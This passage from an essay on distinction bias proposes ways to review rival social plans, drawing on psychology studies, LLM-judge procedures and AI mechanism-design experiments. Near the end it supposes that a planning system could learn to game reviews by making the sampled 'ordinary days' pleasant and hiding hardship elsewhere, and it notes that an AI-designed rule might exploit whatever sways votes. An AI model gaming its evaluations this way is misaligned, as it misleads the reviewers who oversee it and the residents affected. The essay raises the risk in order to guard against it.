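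Hiding the figures may matter as much as separating the plans. *The supremacy of singular subjectivity* (Yang, Hsee and colleagues, 2011) links better decisions to both changes, described in its subtitle as "removing objective specifications and direct comparisons". Shoppers without a specification sheet can still judge speakers by listening to them, but reviewers can't experience a proposed future. The organisers would therefore have to replace each figure with something residents would notice, such as two children sharing a bedroom.

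The instructions given to reviewers also matter. Hsee's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) summarises three studies in which people told to be "rational" more often chose options that made them less happy and had no other benefit. The instruction probably encouraged lay rationalism. Another series of experiments suggests a better prompt. People deciding how far to walk for a voucher mostly ignored how much money they already had. Richer people became less willing to make the effort when the researchers asked them to consider both their wealth and how much they needed the reward given that wealth. Asking about only one worked less well. Organisers could similarly ask reviewers to consider how much space a household would already have and how much it would therefore need extra space, though nobody in these experiments was predicting other people's feelings.

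When one person judges several plans in turn, the order can also affect the result. Qiu and Yeung (2008), in *Mood and Comparative Judgment*, found that happy people who evaluated each option as they saw it favoured the first one more than unhappy people did. Happy people who waited until they had seen every option favoured the last. Varying the order between reviewers would spread this effect across the plans but not remove it.

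### Different reviewers for different plans

The surest way to hide the alternatives is to show each reviewer only one plan. The organisers then have to compare scores from different people, and one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

Random assignment and large groups reduce this problem. Suppose that reviewers' ratings of the same plan have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. With *n* reviewers for each plan, the difference between two plans' average ratings has a margin of error of about

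1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/*n*).

That is 1.3 points with 10 reviewers per plan and 0.4 points with 100, so separate panels of 10 would usually miss a real difference of half a point.

Larger groups don't help if the plan itself changes the standard people apply, which was Birnbaum's objection to comparing ratings from separate groups. *Scale-dependent automatic shifts in brand evaluation standards* (Dimofte and Johansson, 2009) describes such shifts between competing brands when people expect different things of them. People can rate one brand below another on a numerical scale but rate the two as equally good on a verbal one. Reviewers might likewise expect more of an ambitious plan and mark it down for faults they would forgive in a modest one.

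One possible repair is to fix the meaning of points on the scale, for example by defining 3 as a life in which people dread most working days. Another is to have every reviewer also rate the same two real towns, one where life is harder and one where it is easier. If a reviewer gives the harder town *l*, the easier town *h* and the plan *r*, the adjusted score is

100 × (*r* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*).

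A strict reviewer who rates the towns 3 and 7 and the plan 6 produces a score of 75. So does a generous reviewer who rates the towns 5 and 9 and the plan 8. The adjustment becomes unreliable when a reviewer sees little difference between the towns, because dividing by a number close to zero greatly magnifies small differences. It also assumes that the reviewer judges the towns and the plan by the same standard.

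Reference towns also give reviewers something to compare the plan with. Towns that spanned the plans' whole range of living space might work much like a side-by-side comparison, as in the disc-player study. Places residents would know about are safer, because residents will compare themselves with those places anyway. Nobody appears to have tested whether reference towns make ratings comparable without bringing the bias back.

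Reviewers may also interpret the same criterion differently, and neither repair would fully correct this. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge how well one another's answers fit a written set of values. When one model played 20 historical figures and judged kindness by the same criteria, the judges' priorities ranged from secular to sacred. The method uses a statistical model to estimate how much weight each judge gives to different aspects of the criteria, but this requires many verdicts from each judge, which reviewers who see only one plan can't provide.

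### Judging each option alone before comparing

EigenBench, a method for evaluating AI outputs, offers a compromise between separate and side-by-side review. The judge first writes a reflection on each answer separately, then sees both answers and both reflections and picks a winner or declares a tie. It compares the answers in both orders, and if it picks different winners, the result counts as a tie. Chang and colleagues observed that without the reflection step, judges often failed to analyse each answer individually, and they report that the procedure reduces some forms of bias. It also takes a lot of computation, with five model calls for each comparison: two to write the answers, two to reflect on them and one to decide.

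Jeong and colleagues tested a similar procedure called PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then compares the two using its notes. They also tried a version in which the judge explained each answer separately but could see both. The table shows how often judges chose correctly when the worse answer looked polished.

| Judge | Direct comparison | Explained separately, both in view | Analysed alone, then compared |
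|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

For the weaker judges, hiding the other answer helped much more than asking for separate explanations. This fits Hsee and Zhang's guess that separate rooms work best, although these judges were models checking whether an answer followed an instruction, not predicting happiness. The strongest judge gained almost nothing, so current models may not benefit. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR made GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 about 3 points less accurate than direct comparison and made little difference to the other two judges.

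Reviewers might benefit from writing notes before they see the alternatives, because they could later reread that 60 square metres had seemed adequate. But the procedure still ends with a comparison, and they could exaggerate the differences then.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons to save effort. Evaluators mostly give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at first, and later compare the leading candidates in pairs. A rating quickly shows roughly how good an item is, but a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. A comparison is easier to interpret, but a pool of 40 plans contains 780 possible pairs, many of them uninformative. For most of the process, an algorithm chooses the evaluation that would most reduce the expected loss from selecting the wrong items, relative to the evaluation's price. The method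 beat the few existing alternatives in simulations.

Goldberger and Rudi's method of combining ratings with comparisons could help reviewers sort through hundreds of plans, but it wasn't designed to reduce distinction bias. They assume each item has a single underlying value that determines both its ratings and its comparisons. If Hsee and Zhang are right, ratings and comparisons follow different curves, so combining them mixes two different quantities. The method relies most on comparisons when choosing between close contenders, where a slight exaggeration is most likely to change the result.

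### Trying a future before choosing it

Reviewers could replace some of their predictions with reports from people who already live in similar conditions, such as in a town with a four-day working week. These people may differ from future residents, since someone who moved to a quiet town probably likes quiet. A pilot that randomly assigns volunteers to conditions, as the university housing lottery did with students, avoids much of that problem.

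A pilot also has to last long enough to show whether early effects persist. The German home buyers' early gain in satisfaction mostly faded, so a four-month pilot would have made buying a home look far better than it was for them. Pilots can also mislead because participants live among people who aren't taking part. A household that receives a guaranteed income may enjoy being better off than its neighbours, but that advantage would disappear if everyone received the same income.

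Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people experience rival rules for sharing money, one of them designed by an AI system, before voting on them. Groups of four played an online game in which each player received between 2 and 10 coins a round and could put any number into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the rule then divided it among the players. If four players with 10 coins each contributed everything and shared the fund equally, each would end the round with 16. If one of them contributed nothing while the others contributed everything, that player would end with 22, so equal sharing rewards holding back.

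After ten practice rounds with equal sharing, each group played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another. The researchers varied which rule came first. Players then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for more money. A rule's chance of being used in the last four rounds equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

| Rival to the AI's rule | How the rival divided the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
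|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66% of 776 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player contributed | 61% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins each player contributed | 55% of 1,744 |
| Trained human referees | By the referee's judgment | 62% of 244 |

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It did not win in every condition. When one player received 10 coins and the others only 2, it got 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, with no reliable difference between the two rules.

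The players learned what each rule was like by playing under it rather than by interpreting a description. But they didn't evaluate the rules entirely separately, because they knew before trying either one that they would vote, and they could remember the first while playing under the second. The experiment also can't show that experience changed anyone's vote, because it had no comparison group that voted after only reading about the rules. Koster and colleagues leave open whether descriptions would have produced different results, noting that people sometimes choose differently when they learn about risks from experience.

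Voting after experience also changes what a planner learns. The AI trained on simulated players that imitated real ones and voted after playing, so it could not win votes with an attractive description. It could still have exploited whatever sways votes after ten rounds. A rule that works well for half an hour may also cause resentment if it stays in place for a decade.

Simulated residents are useful only if they behave like real ones. Koster and colleagues trained another AI-designed rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, and real players preferred the rule trained on imitations of people by 57% to 43%. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that designers need accurate models of people to find a good rule, but need data from people living under that rule to build the models. One answer is to alternate between collecting real votes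 and improving the rule. Starting from a random rule, researchers needed about seven cycles to produce one that was more popular than strong human designs. Repeating the process this way is practical for a short game but not for a whole society. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and warn that majority votes can override minorities and leave out deliberation.

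### A proposed protocol for three plans

The following proposed protocol combines several of these procedures. Nobody has tested it. Suppose a planning system offers Plans A, B and C for a region of a million people. All the figures are invented.

Before anyone sees a plan, the organisers write down minimum standards, for example that every household can heat its home and that anyone may move away. Three small panels then check one plan each against them. The panels work separately because Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes experiments in which options worse than a natural reference point tended to look better beside others than alone. Plan C fails because one household in fifty could not afford heating. The planning system revises it, and the new version passes.

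Next, an independent writer describes an ordinary day under each plan for several residents, including one of the worst off. The descriptions include chores, friends and travel, so that reviewers don't forget the parts of life the plans share. They mention crowded kitchens and spare rooms instead of floor areas. The organisers randomly assign 100 reviewers to each plan. Each reviewer reads about only that plan, predicts how its residents would feel, and then rates the two reference towns.

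Finally, a new panel compares the plans side by side, but only on values that don't depend on being felt, such as lives saved and equal treatment. It doesn't see incomes or floor areas. To keep the example short, the table includes only one of the values this panel compares.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ordinary day, adjusted score | 58 | 75 | 70 |
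| Road deaths a year | 40 | 60 | 45 |

Suppose the margin of error for the difference between two scores is 8 points. Plans B and C are then too close to separate on daily life, and C would have 15 fewer deaths a year, so C is the better of the two. Choosing between A and C is harder, because A would have five fewer deaths a year but daily life under C scores 12 points higher, about an eighth of the gap between the reference towns. The protocol can't determine how much daily happiness is worth a life. The organisers should decide that before they see the results, because anyone who reads 58 next to 70 is back in joint evaluation and may exaggerate the difference.

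For three plans, the protocol needs 300 reviewers, four panels and a writer, whereas one panel could compare the plans in an afternoon. Twenty plans would need 2,000 reviewers, so the organisers would first have to shorten the list with quick ratings.

Showing each reviewer only one plan would still leave some errors. As Hsee (1998) showed with the broken crockery, people who see one option may mark it down for flaws that don't reduce its value. The organisers should therefore check whether the losing plan is at least as good as the winner in every respect. Reviewers who see a single plan may also be influenced by prejudices they would be embarrassed to defend in a comparison.

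A description of an ordinary day leaves out rare events, such as a flood or a serious illness. Reviewers may also learn little from it about a way of life that nobody has experienced. If the planning system took part in many reviews, it could learn to design pleasant days for the writer to describe and put the unpleasant ones elsewhere in the year. Choosing the days at random would make this harder.

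The organisers also have to decide which values to include in the final comparison, and their decision can change which plan wins. If they count privacy only when people feel its loss, a plan with surveillance that residents never notice won't be rated lower for it. If they include privacy even when nobody feels its loss, the same plan may come last.
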